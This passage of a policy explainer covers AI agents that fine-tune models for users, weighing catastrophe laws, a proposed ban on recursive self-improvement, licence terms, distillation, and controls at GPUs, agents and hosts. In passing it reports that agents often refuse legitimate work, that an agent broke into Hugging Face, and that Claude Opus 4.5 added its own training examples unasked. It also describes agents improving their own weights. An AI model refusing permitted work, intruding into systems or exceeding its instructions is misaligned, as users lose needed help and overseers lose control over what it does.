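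The laws can affect delegated training indirectly, because they regulate companies that develop the models behind the strongest agents. But they focus on catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 doesn't seem to have caused harm on that scale. New York's law also lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, possibly a user who gave its agent careless instructions.

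California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need more laws.

### Would a ban on AI that builds better AI apply?

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Congress hasn't passed it. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

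Whether the narrower ban would cover the bicycle shop depends on what "better" means. Claude can make Qwen3-4B better at answering emails, but the resulting model is still far less capable than Claude. If the ban applied only when an AI system produced a model more capable than itself, the shop's training run would be legal. If it applied whenever an AI system improved any model, the shop and everyone who uses Hugging Face's training skill would be breaking the law.

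The harder cases fall between these two. A coding agent running on an open-weight model can fine-tune a copy of that model, then run on the improved copy in the next round. This is literally recursive self-improvement, even if the model is small and the gains soon stop. Zhou and colleagues' agents worked on a weak model, but a laboratory could use the methods those agents found on a strong one.

A compute threshold would exempt small projects, but it would also exempt low-compute experiments that laboratories use to learn how to improve their largest models. Legislators who want to stop those experiments will have to regulate some ordinary research as well. A rule that applied only to developers of frontier models would affect far fewer people and would still cover those able to produce a stronger successor.

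### Licences, service terms and distillation

Private contracts already restrict some of what public law allows. The developer of an open-weight model can ban particular uses in its licence, but it has to find a violation before it can enforce the ban, and it can't see what happens on the user's own machine. The developer can also lose its open-source exemption under the AI Act by adding restrictions. According to the Commission's guidelines, a ban on commercial use or a cap on the number of users disqualifies a licence, though proportionate limits for public safety may be acceptable.

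Anyone who uses a coding agent is also bound by its provider's terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, as Reuters notes in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Anthropic evidently accepts using Claude Code to submit a training job, since it lists Hugging Face's training skill among its plugins. The risk of breaching the terms is greater when the agent's answers become the training data. A general assistant trained on thousands of Claude's answers might compete with Claude, while a model that drafts emails for one bicycle shop hardly does.

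Users may not realise that an agent is adding a closed model's output to the training data. In PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote some of the training examples itself without anyone suggesting it. A user who plans to sell a model should therefore tell the agent which sources it may use and record where each example came from. Public datasets often contain answers from closed models too. Someone who downloads one may never have agreed to the original company's terms, but the company may still object to the resulting product.

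Distillation has also become a national policy issue. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) that on 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and Reuters reports that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique.

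The advisory accuses the companies, not the people who fine-tune their models. But Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most popular starting points for small projects, so any restriction on them would affect many users who had nothing to do with the dispute. Keeping a copy of the base model and its licence protects a user if the download disappears, but it wouldn't make a prohibited use legal.

### Control at the GPU, the agent or the host

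Large training runs need thousands of GPUs, which only a limited number of companies can supply. Monitoring GPU providers is therefore a natural way to look for dangerous projects. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers train certain large models that could assist cyberattacks.

Reporting thresholds don't work for small models. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed could finish the 50-million-token run in about 50 minutes, for around $2.40. A threshold low enough to include that job would also include nearly every student project and company experiment. A person with a suitable graphics card at home wouldn't appear in the reports.

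Checking what customers train is much more intrusive than checking who they are. Verifying a customer's name helps investigators trace them after a crime, and an ordinary customer gives up only a few minutes and some privacy. To judge the training, the provider would have to read the data, and a hospital that fine-tunes a model on patients' letters has good reason not to allow that.

The agent can more easily recognise a harmful purpose because it has the user's request, the script and often the data. A few companies develop the strongest agents, so a change to their products would reach many users quickly. But Wintermute and colleagues found that agents often refuse legitimate work. People can also remove a model's safeguards without an agent.

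An agent that refused all training on harmful data would also make it harder to study problems such as emergent misalignment. Large laboratories can write their own training software, so this would mainly affect students and small teams. Requiring agents to show the data and ask before publishing would interfere with legitimate work much less than banning whole categories of training would.

Hosts have the advantage of seeing the finished model. A host could test how often popular models refuse dangerous requests and display the result, much as it displays malware warnings. A cut-off at 200 downloads would still leave about 426,000 models to test, by The AI Wire's figures, but many are copies or conversions of the same weights, and the host could start with the most popular.

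Removing every model that failed would be a mistake, because defenders can also do security work with models that lack safeguards. Removal pushes models to other sites, as happened when Civitai banned models of real people. A clear label would warn a business that wants a safe chatbot and leave the model available to researchers, though it would also help someone find a model that refuses nothing.

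For the most serious misuse, the training data may be a better place for controls than any of these three, since agents can already build capable biology models on one GPU when given the data. Restricting access to a few especially dangerous datasets would affect far fewer people than monitoring every small training job. It would burden biologists who need the data for legitimate work, so the restrictions would have to include a quick way for them to get access.
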